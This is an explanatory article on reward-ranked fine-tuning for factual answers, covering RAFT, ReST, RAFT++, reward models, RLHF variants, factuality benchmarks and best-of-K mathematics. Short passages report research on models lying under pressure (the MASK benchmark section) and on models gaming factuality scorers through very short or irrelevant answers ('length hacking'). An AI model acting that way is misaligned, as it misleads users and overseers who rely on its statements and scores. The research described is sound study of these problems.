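# Reward-ranked fine-tuning for factual answers: training a language model on its own best-scored responses instead of using full reinforcement learning

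## Background: false answers, reward models and reinforcement learning

In reward-ranked fine-tuning, a developer has a language model answer each question several times, scores every answer, and trains the model further on the highest-scoring ones. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) named the method in *RAFT* and proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Other developers call much the same method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Developers can score answers for politeness, correct arithmetic or anything else they can quantify. When they score answers for truth, they hope the model will state fewer falsehoods.

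*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models on popular misconceptions. One of its questions is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, replied that you may develop arthritis. A model that answered this question four times could give four different answers: that you may develop arthritis, that nothing in particular happens, that the pop comes from gas in the joint fluid and the habit does not cause arthritis, and "I don't know".

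Reward-ranked fine-tuning would use a scorer to give each of the four answers a number, then train the model to make the highest-scoring answer more likely. If the scorer is a good fact-checker, the third answer probably wins. But if it favours confident, cautious-sounding health advice, the arthritis warning could win, and training would then make the model more likely to repeat that false claim.

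### Where the different answers come from

A language model has no single stored answer to a question. Given a question $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The model answers by sampling from this distribution, so its answers to the same question can differ. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Sampling at a given temperature means raising each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its answers no longer vary.

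A language model assigns probability to false answers for at least two reasons. Sometimes it has not learned the subject. GPT-3, for example, gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. In other cases the model has learned false statements that are likely in its training text because people keep writing them, which Lin and colleagues call "imitative falsehoods". Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but that nobody wants it to assert the misconception half the time. Choosing among samples looks promising for this second kind of error, because the model often already gives the true answer some probability, but less promising for errors like the multiplication.

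Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way to change the distribution. The developer supplies a question and a target answer, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for that answer. Traditionally, people write the targets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Reward-ranked fine-tuning uses the same training step but takes its targets from the model itself.

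### Reward models

Writing good answers is slow work, and comparing two answers is usually easier. A reward model is a scorer that a developer fits to such comparisons. It is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number, $r(x,y)$. The fitting rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

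$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons, with $y_w$ the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

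Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. One could add ten points to every answer to the knuckle question and the fit would be exactly as good. So a reward model of this kind can rank answers to the same question, but the comparisons do not settle whether a 3 on one question beats a 2 on another. (This suits a method that picks a winner question by question.)

The formula also has no term for truth, so a falsehood lowers an answer's score only to the extent that labellers noticed falsehoods and ranked answers lower for them. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt. During training, they prioritised helpfulness when it conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, and they told labellers to reverse that priority only in the final evaluations. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on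 some labellers' rankings predicted the other labellers' choices about 70% of the time.

### The RLHF objective and three ways to pursue it

RLHF trains the model to raise the reward model's score, with a brake. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

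Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the product of SFT, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained model's own answers, measured in nats. If a model dropped half of its original probability mass and kept the rest in proportion, its divergence from the starting model would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

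The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the arthritis answer and the harmless answer start out equally likely, and the reward model puts the harmless one a point ahead. With $\beta = 1$ the ideal trained model gives the harmless answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.2$ it does so about 148 times as often. In both cases the solution reweights answers that the starting model could already give, and an answer that it would practically never give needs an enormous score to surface. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, too expensive to compute, so in practice developers need an algorithm that approaches the solution by other means.

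Ouyang and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO draws answers from the current model, scores them, and compares the outcome at each token with the prediction of a separate network, called the critic or value network. It makes tokens more likely if they did better than predicted and less likely if they did worse, and a clipping rule removes the incentive for large changes in a single update. According to Dong and colleagues, PPO typically holds four models in memory at once: the model being trained, the reference model, the critic and the reward model.

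GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, observes that the critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and that it is hard to train well when only the end of an answer receives a score. GRPO instead draws $K$ answers to the same question and measures each against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

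If a checker scores two of the four knuckle answers 1 and the other two 0, the first two get an advantage of $+1$ and the others $-1$, so the update raises the probability of the first two and lowers that of the others. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the scores contribute nothing to the update for that question.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, call online methods such as GRPO the de facto standard for training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. GRPO setups vary considerably. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, while Chen and colleagues drew four. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO with a KL penalty, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it. The term "full reinforcement learning" is therefore slightly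 imprecise, and a comparison with it depends on which version the experimenters ran.

DPO (direct preference optimization) avoids the reinforcement learning loop altogether. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for $\pi^*$ above for the reward and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels because only differences count. What remains is an ordinary loss on pairs of a better and a worse answer:

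$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising it makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

### Factuality, truthfulness and honesty

People use "factuality", "truthfulness" and "honesty" interchangeably, but the differences matter when one of them has to be scored. Factuality is whether the claims in an answer are true. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" passes, and a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. Honesty is whether what a model states matches what it represents as true.

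Honesty is harder to measure than accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not infer a model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as a proxy for its belief. It then puts the model under pressure to say something else, for example in a press statement, and counts a lie when the statement contradicts the belief. By this standard, a model that gives the arthritis story in answer to neutral questions and repeats it under pressure is wrong but honest. A model is accurate but dishonest if it answers the neutral questions correctly and then warns of arthritis in advertising copy for a joint supplement. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty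 tended to fall (−0.60).

A scorer that checks whether answers are true directly targets factuality and truthfulness. Its input is the answer and perhaps some evidence, but not the model's reply to a neutral version of the question. Training against such a scorer may well make a model more honest as a side effect, but the score would not show whether it had.

### What the tests count

Long answers mix true and false claims, so a single verdict on the whole answer says little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split each answer into short statements with one piece of information apiece and check every statement against a source such as Wikipedia. If an answer contains $T$ checkable claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, then

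- factual precision is $F/T$,
- the hallucination rate is $1 - F/T$,
- the detail level is $F$.

A biography with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, has a precision of 75%, a hallucination rate of 25% and a detail level of 30. Keeping only the ten safest claims may raise precision to 100% while lowering the detail level to 10. A rise in precision alone is therefore weak evidence of a better answer, so precision should be reported with the detail level.

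The standard prompt for this kind of test is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Min and colleagues used 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure. The precision of the early 2023 version of ChatGPT fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that some people would answer incorrectly, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote them with GPT-3 as the target and discarded questions it consistently answered correctly, so the set is harder than a random sample of questions. They score informativeness as well as truthfulness, so a model that always declines to comment can't do well on both.

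PopQA, from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), tests plain recall of facts with about 14,000 short questions. The questions are built from the database Wikidata and cover 16 types of relationship, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is. Each is labelled with its subject's popularity, based on Wikipedia page views. An answer counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer, so a reply that names several candidates is marked correct if one of them matches.

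TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, FActScore leaves it out of the average, and PopQA marks it wrong. Training a model to abstain more often can therefore raise its score on one test and lower it on another without changing what the model knows.

### Three views of what matters

Dong and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model on its best-scored answers, on the view that this brings the gains people want from reinforcement learning, with less memory and steadier training. *DeepSeekMath* supports using full reinforcement learning despite its greater memory use and less steady training, because the model then also learns from bad answers, which selection discards. Others hold that the scorer matters more than the choice between the two methods. They can cite Chen and colleagues, who changed only the reward and got models that differed markedly in precision, detail and relevance.

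## How the method works: sample, rank, fine-tune

RAFT, the algorithm that Dong and colleagues proposed, repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of $b$ prompts and have the current model sample $K$ answers to each.
2. Score all $bK$ answers and keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the $b$ kept answers, then return to step 1 with the new model.

The loop stops when the average reward levels off. In their language experiments, Dong and colleagues used $b = 2048$ and $K$ of up to 32, so a round could produce 65,536 answers, of which 2,048 became training targets. The model trained on those targets twice before generating new answers, and a run with $K = 32$ typically took 10 to 12 rounds. They started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, after SFT on conversations. They scored answers with a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness,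 so the scores measured general preference rather than truth. The reward model picked the answer that people preferred in about 75% of held-out pairs.

The loss in step 3 is the ordinary SFT loss over the kept set $\mathcal{B}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{B}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The reward only determines which answers enter $\mathcal{B}$ and does not appear in this formula. The other $K-1$ answers to each prompt contribute nothing.

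Selection supplies essentially all of the learning signal. Suppose the developer sampled at temperature 1 and kept one of the $K$ answers at random. The first update would then change nothing on average, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

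In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert recommends training a second model on randomly chosen answers as a control. If the model trained on the best-scored answers does no better, the scorer or the samples are not providing a useful signal.

### The settings

RAFT has few settings. The batch size $b$ determines how many prompts the model trains on before it samples again. $K$ sets how strict the selection is, since one answer in $K$ survives. The third setting is the sampling temperature. Dong and colleagues varied $K$ and the temperature and measured the average reward on held-out prompts:

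| $K$ | Temperature | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.772 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.198 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.180 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.143 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.251 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 2.329 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 2.294 |

At a temperature of 0.85, training with $K = 8$ raised the starting model's reward by about 1.41 points, and quadrupling $K$ to 32 added only another 0.15. Training with the larger $K$ also took fewer rounds (10 to 12, rather than 15 to 18), which partly offset the extra sampling.

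Sampling temperature had little effect on the final score. Before any training, the best of eight answers, which serve as training targets, scored 3.41 on average at temperature 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. The final models differed by only 0.055, a difference that a rerun might reverse. Dong and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because the best-of-8 answers improve from round to round. They also suggest that hotter sampling may generalise better, since at 0.7 the model scored much lower on test prompts than on training prompts. Hotter sampling also left the final model with a more varied vocabulary. They advise using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensible text, and making up the lost reward with a larger $K$.

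The last setting is an optional KL term. RAFT puts it inside the score and ranks the answers by

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the initial model. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 148 times as likely as it was under the initial model loses half a point. This is a weaker brake than a penalty in the training objective, because it works only through the choice among $K$ answers. If all $K$ have drifted equally far, the ranking stays the same. In experiments with $K = 8$ and temperature 1.0, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and cut the final reward from 2.143 to 2.029. Fluency and diversity barely changed, so Dong and colleagues leave the term to developers who need an explicit limit on drift.

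### Why the scale of the reward does not matter

Step 2 only picks the response with the highest of $K$ scores. Doubling all the scores, or applying any other strictly increasing function, doesn't change which response it picks, even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. The arbitrary overall level of a reward model's scores for each prompt therefore doesn't affect the choice. PPO uses the scores themselves, so developers often recentre or normalise them first. Shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change GRPO's advantages either, but stretching one part of the scale more than another does.

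Dong and colleagues tested this robustness by adding random noise to the rewards. In one version, they also shifted all the scores for some prompts by the same amount. RAFT's training curve stayed close to the noise-free one. The shared shift could not have changed any ranking. The noise on individual answers sometimes ranked a second-best answer first, but that answer was usually still better than the model's average.

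A drawback of ranking is that it uses only the order of the rewards. An answer that wins by 0.01 points counts as much in training as one that wins by five, and the best of $K$ bad answers still becomes a target. The scale of the rewards does matter when the KL term is used, because doubling every reward halves the relative weight of the penalty.

### A worked example: four biographies

Suppose a developer asks a model "Tell me a bio of Mary Anning" and samples four answers. With invented counts, a fact-checker's results might be:

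| Answer | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, two paragraphs | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| B, one paragraph | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| C, one sentence | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| D, a full page | 40 | 24 | 60% |

Answer C reads: "Mary Anning (1799–1847) was an English fossil collector from Lyme Regis." Its five claims are the two dates, the nationality, the occupation and the town. If the score is factual precision, C scores highest and becomes the training target.

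Fine-tuning then raises the probability of each token of C given the tokens before it, such as "English" after "was an" and "fossil" after "English". The last of these tokens is the marker that ends the answer, so the model becomes more likely to stop after one sentence. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, the total probability of continuing falls, and this includes continuations that lead to B's true claims. The update also contains no information about which of D's claims were false. If D said that Anning studied at Oxford (she did not), the fact-checker may well have caught the error, but that only lowered D's score, and training then discarded D.

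The four answers average about 79% precision and 16.75 supported claims. The kept answer has 100% precision but only 5 supported claims. If short answers win on thousands of prompts, the model will learn to write one-sentence biographies, and a test that measures only precision will show a large improvement. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) reports the numbers of correct and incorrect facts alongside the percentage. Those counts would show that moving from A to C results in nine fewer errors and 16 fewer correct facts.

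A different scorer would keep a different answer. Counting only supported claims ranks D first, even though it contains 16 unsupported ones. Subtracting unsupported claims from supported ones gives A 12 points, B 14, C 5 and D 8, so B ranks first, and most readers would probably prefer it too.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses reward-ranked fine-tuning as a baseline. The model generates eight answers per prompt, a checker computes the percentage of correct claims in each, and the model is fine-tuned on the answer with the highest percentage, regardless of length. The paper's DPO baseline pairs only answers whose lengths differ by less than 10%, to prevent what the paper calls "length hacking".

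*Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that Chen and colleagues include terms for detail and relevance in their reward to keep the model from giving very short answers. The relevance term matters because a model can earn reward for detail by stating true facts that have little to do with the question. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead trains a model to aim for the level of factuality the prompt requests, which lets the user choose the trade-off.

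### Earlier forms of the idea

The loop predates language-model assistants. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and used it to train a program for the board game Hex. A slow tree search looked ahead for strong moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the improved network guided the next search. RAFT replaces the tree search with sampling $K$ answers and scoring them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to reasoning in language models. It has a model write out its reasoning for each question and trains it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. STaR draws only one answer per question, at temperature zero. When that answer is wrong, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint, has it write reasoning towards that answer, and trains it on that reasoning with the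 hint removed.

### Which answers to keep

One selection rule keeps the best answer to each prompt, and another keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. Lambert compares them using made-up scores for five prompts with four answers each. The best answers per prompt score 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The top five answers overall score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which is slightly better on average, but two of them answer the third prompt and none answers the fifth.

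Dong and colleagues note that selecting the highest-scoring responses across all prompts uses samples more efficiently than selecting the best response to each prompt, but only if scores are comparable between prompts, and a typical reward model's scores are not. Factual precision is comparable, since 90% means the same thing for any biography. But models are more accurate about famous people, so selecting across all prompts would fill most of the training set with their biographies. Selecting per prompt keeps obscure people in, but the best available answer about one of them may be mostly false.

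A threshold avoids training on answers like that. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) kept every answer that scored above a set level. A prompt can then contribute several targets, or none if every answer fails. With a threshold of 80% precision, the Anning example would yield both B and C.

ReST also reuses its samples. After one round of sampling, Gulcehre and colleagues fine-tuned the model several times in a row, raising the threshold each time so that each step used fewer but better answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold might rise from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They also lowered the learning rate at each step, because models quickly overfit small datasets, and kept training on the original human-written data. They tested ReST on machine translation, with a learned scorer of translation quality. On a German–English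 benchmark, the average reward (out of 100) was 70.9 after ordinary supervised training, 71.9 after adding the model's own translations without any filter, and 77.8 after four filtering steps. The small gain from unfiltered samples fits the argument that the training signal comes from selection.

### One round or several, and where each round starts

A second round of sampling, followed by three filtering steps, raised the same translation model's score from 77.8 to 83.1. More rounds can help because the improved model produces better candidates than the original.

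Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested whether one large round would work as well as several smaller ones. They trained PaLM 2, a Google model, on mathematics problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem and keeping the correct ones. After three rounds the model solved 41.9% of the test problems. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%, below the 41% that the model reached after two ordinary rounds. The advantage of repeated rounds was modest, and it did not extend to programming problems. There, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse on the test set while performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since there were only 2,342 programming problems, compared with 7,500 in mathematics.

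In each round, RAFT and ReST fine-tune the latest model. STaR and the method of Singh and colleagues use the latest model to produce the answers but fine-tune the original model on them, so drift does not build up across rounds. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming. Both did about equally well on the benchmark that supplied the training problems, but restarting from the original model gave substantially better results on a second benchmark not used for training. This is a reason to restart when training a general assistant, since a developer who trains on biographies presumably wants the model to remain good at everything else.

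### RAFT++: correcting for stale answers

Even within one round, the model moves away from the answers it trains on. A developer usually splits the kept answers into smaller batches and updates the model after each one. From the second update on, the answers come from a slightly older model. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, corrected for this with two devices from PPO and named the result RAFT++. It maximises

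$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \min\big(s_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)\cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[r(x,y)=\max_i r(x,y_i)\Big]$$

$$s_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all sampled answers, $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the model that produced the answers. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a top-scoring answer and 0 for any other, so RAFT++ still learns only from the top-scoring answers. Xiong and colleagues used a checker that marks each answer right or wrong, so many answers tie for the top score, and they kept all the correct ones.

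The ratio $s_t$ is an importance weight. It scales each token's gradient by how much more or less likely the token has become since the answer was sampled, so a token that is now half as likely counts half as much. The weights approximately correct for training the current model on answers from an older version. At the first update every ratio is 1, so the gradient differs from RAFT's only in the averaging over answer length.

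Clipping limits how far one batch can push the model. Because every kept answer has a positive weight, the clipped term simplifies to $\min(s_t, 1+\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token whose probability was 0.5 at sampling gets no further push once that probability reaches 0.6. The plain RAFT loss would keep pushing it towards 1.

With importance weights but no clipping, the model did worse in training than with plain RAFT. Xiong and colleagues think that importance ratios far from 1 are rare but cause destabilising updates. With both weights and clipping, the model learned faster than with RAFT and scored close to GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

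### More samples for harder questions

All of these methods sample the same number of answers for every prompt, so keeping every correct answer gives easy prompts more weight in the training set. With $K = 32$, a prompt the model gets right 90% of the time yields about 29 targets, and one it gets right 5% of the time yields one or two. Singh and colleagues limited the imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

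Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, changed the sampling instead. Let $p_i$ be the share of answers to prompt $i$ that the checker accepts, and let $G_i$ be the typical size of the gradient from an accepted answer. If prompt $i$ gets $K_i$ samples, the variance of the estimated gradient is at most

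$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i K_i}$$

For a fixed total number of samples, this bound is smallest when $K_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. If two prompts have equal gradients and acceptance rates of 90% and 10%, the harder one gets three times as many samples. The easier prompt then yields three times as many accepted answers as the harder one, compared with nine times under equal sampling.

Taken literally, this rule would spend most of the budget on prompts that the model can't answer at all, or whose answer key is wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore add a damping term:

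$$K_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\beta-1}}}, \qquad \alpha > 0,\ \beta \ge 2$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. As $p_i$ approaches zero, so does $K_i$. With $\beta = 2$ and equal gradients, the allocation peaks at an acceptance rate of $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and falls on either side. The developer first has to estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$ from a preliminary set of answers to each prompt.

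Yao and colleagues added this rule to RAFT++ and trained two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned two to four times as fast, measured in update steps, which don't count the computation used to generate the preliminary answers. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 36.4% with RAFT++ alone to 39.6%. The 7-billion-parameter model also learned faster but finished at about 49.1% with or without the rule.

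It is unclear how well sampling more responses to hard questions works for factual answers. Further attempts at a mathematics problem that the model rarely solves may produce a valid derivation worth learning from, but if the model rarely gives the right birth date for an obscure person, further attempts may only produce a lucky guess.

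## What choosing the best of K answers does to a model, in numbers

If a scorer never gives two answers the same score, $K$ alone determines how far one round of selection can move a model. Let $u(y)$ be the probability that a fresh answer from the model scores lower than $y$. An answer with $u = 0.9$ scores higher than 90% of the model's answers. If the model has very many possible answers and none is likely on its own, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, however the raw scores are distributed.

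For $y$ to win, the other $K-1$ answers must all score lower, which happens with probability $u(y)^{K-1}$. Any of the $K$ draws could have produced $y$, so the winner has the distribution

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) = K\,u(y)^{K-1}\,\pi(y \mid x)$$

The multiplier $K\,u^{K-1}$ can't exceed $K$. With $K = 8$, the very best answers become almost eight times as likely, and the median answer becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Only answers in roughly the top quarter become more likely. The same limit holds when scores tie, because an answer must be drawn to be chosen, and the chance of drawing it in $K$ attempts is at most $K$ times the chance of drawing it once.

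The win rate over a single draw follows from symmetry. If the model writes one extra answer, each of the $K+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best, so the winner of the original $K$ beats the extra one with probability $K/(K+1)$. The KL divergence is the average log of the multiplier over the winners. Since $\log u$ averages $-1/K$ over the winners,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi) = \log K + (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_K}[\log u] = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

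| $K$ | Win rate over one draw | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| 512 | 99.8% | 5.24 | 3.04 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. The others hold for any scorer without ties.

### When the same answer comes up twice

Papers on best-of-$K$ long quoted the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and that $K/(K+1)$ is likewise an upper bound on the win rate. For a finite set of answers with distinct scores, the exact distribution is

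$$\pi_K(y \mid x) = F(y)^K - F^-(y)^K$$

where $F(y)$ is the probability that a fresh answer scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If a model has just two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The win rate, with a tie counted as half a win, tops out at 75%. Beirami and colleagues found a large gap with a real model too, on the prompt "What is the capital of France?", to which a model has few likely answers.

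Many factual questions have short answers like this. Suppose a model gives the right birth year for someone with probability $p = 0.05$, and the scorer marks answers only as right or wrong. The winner is right whenever the pool holds at least one right answer, and the chance of that is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

This comes to 34% for $K = 8$ and 81% for $K = 32$. The divergence at $K = 8$ is about 0.40 nats, a third of the 1.20 nats given by the formula.

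At $p = 0$ the chance is zero for every $K$, and more rounds don't help, since any multiple of zero is zero. A language model rarely gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, but one in a million is nearly as bad, because 512 draws would produce the answer only 0.05% of the time.

Rare answers also demand a better scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well the starting model covers a target way of answering with a coefficient $C$. If the target always gives one particular answer, $C$ is $1/p$. They prove that, for any method of choosing among samples, there are cases in which it falls short of the target by at least

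$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and true rewards between 0 and 1, this worst-case shortfall is at least 0.11 for an answer with $p = 0.05$ and at least 0.79 for one with $p = 0.001$.

### Why more rounds beat more samples

Dong and colleagues give a bound on how much selection can raise the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, then

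$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le K} r(x,y_i)\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{B^2}{2}\log K}$$

Going from $K = 8$ to $K = 32$ quadruples the sampling but raises the last term by only 29%. Doubling that term from its value at $K = 8$ would require $K = 4096$.

Training for a second round takes far fewer samples than getting the same result by raising $K$ in a single round. If the model has learned the best-of-$K$ distribution perfectly, each answer it writes in the second round is as good as the best of $K$ original answers, so the best of $K$ such answers is as good as the best of $K^2$ original ones. After $t$ rounds the model matches best-of-$K^t$. Three rounds at $K = 8$ therefore equal one round at $K = 512$, but use 24 samples per question instead of 512. Using the 24 samples in a single round would give a bound about 29% lower than the three rounds do.

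Repetition also uses up the variety that selection depends on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a softer rule that picks one of $K$ samples with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. They proved that each perfectly learned round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

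where $r_*$ is the highest reward within the original model's reach. The factor $(K-1)/K$ is already 0.875 at $K = 8$, so a larger $K$ adds little to this guarantee, which depends mostly on how much the scores still vary. As the rounds go on, the variance shrinks to zero and the model gives only top-scoring answers. For factual questions this may be welcome if the scorer is right about which answers are best, though the model also loses other good answers that score slightly lower.

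### Why real training falls short

Ten perfect rounds at $K = 32$ would match the best of about $10^{15}$ original answers. The models that Dong and colleagues trained fell far short of this. At temperature 1.0, their final scores were below the average for the best of $K$ answers from the untrained model, by about 0.34 points with $K = 8$ and 1.14 points with $K = 32$. The comparison is rough, because the final scores come from held-out prompts and a fixed test-time sampling setup, but it suggests that all the rounds together achieved less than one perfectly learned round would have. Using $K = 32$ instead of $K = 8$ made the first round's training targets 0.95 points better, but little of that gain reached the final model, so the main limit was probably how much the model learned from its targets.

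One reason is that the model trains on only one winner per prompt, not the full best-of-$K$ distribution, and must generalize from a few thousand winners. That may be feasible for tone or layout, but learning one person's birth date doesn't help the model predict another's. An answer that the model rarely gives may also be missing from the samples in every round, so training never reinforces it, even though the ideal calculation multiplies its probability each round.

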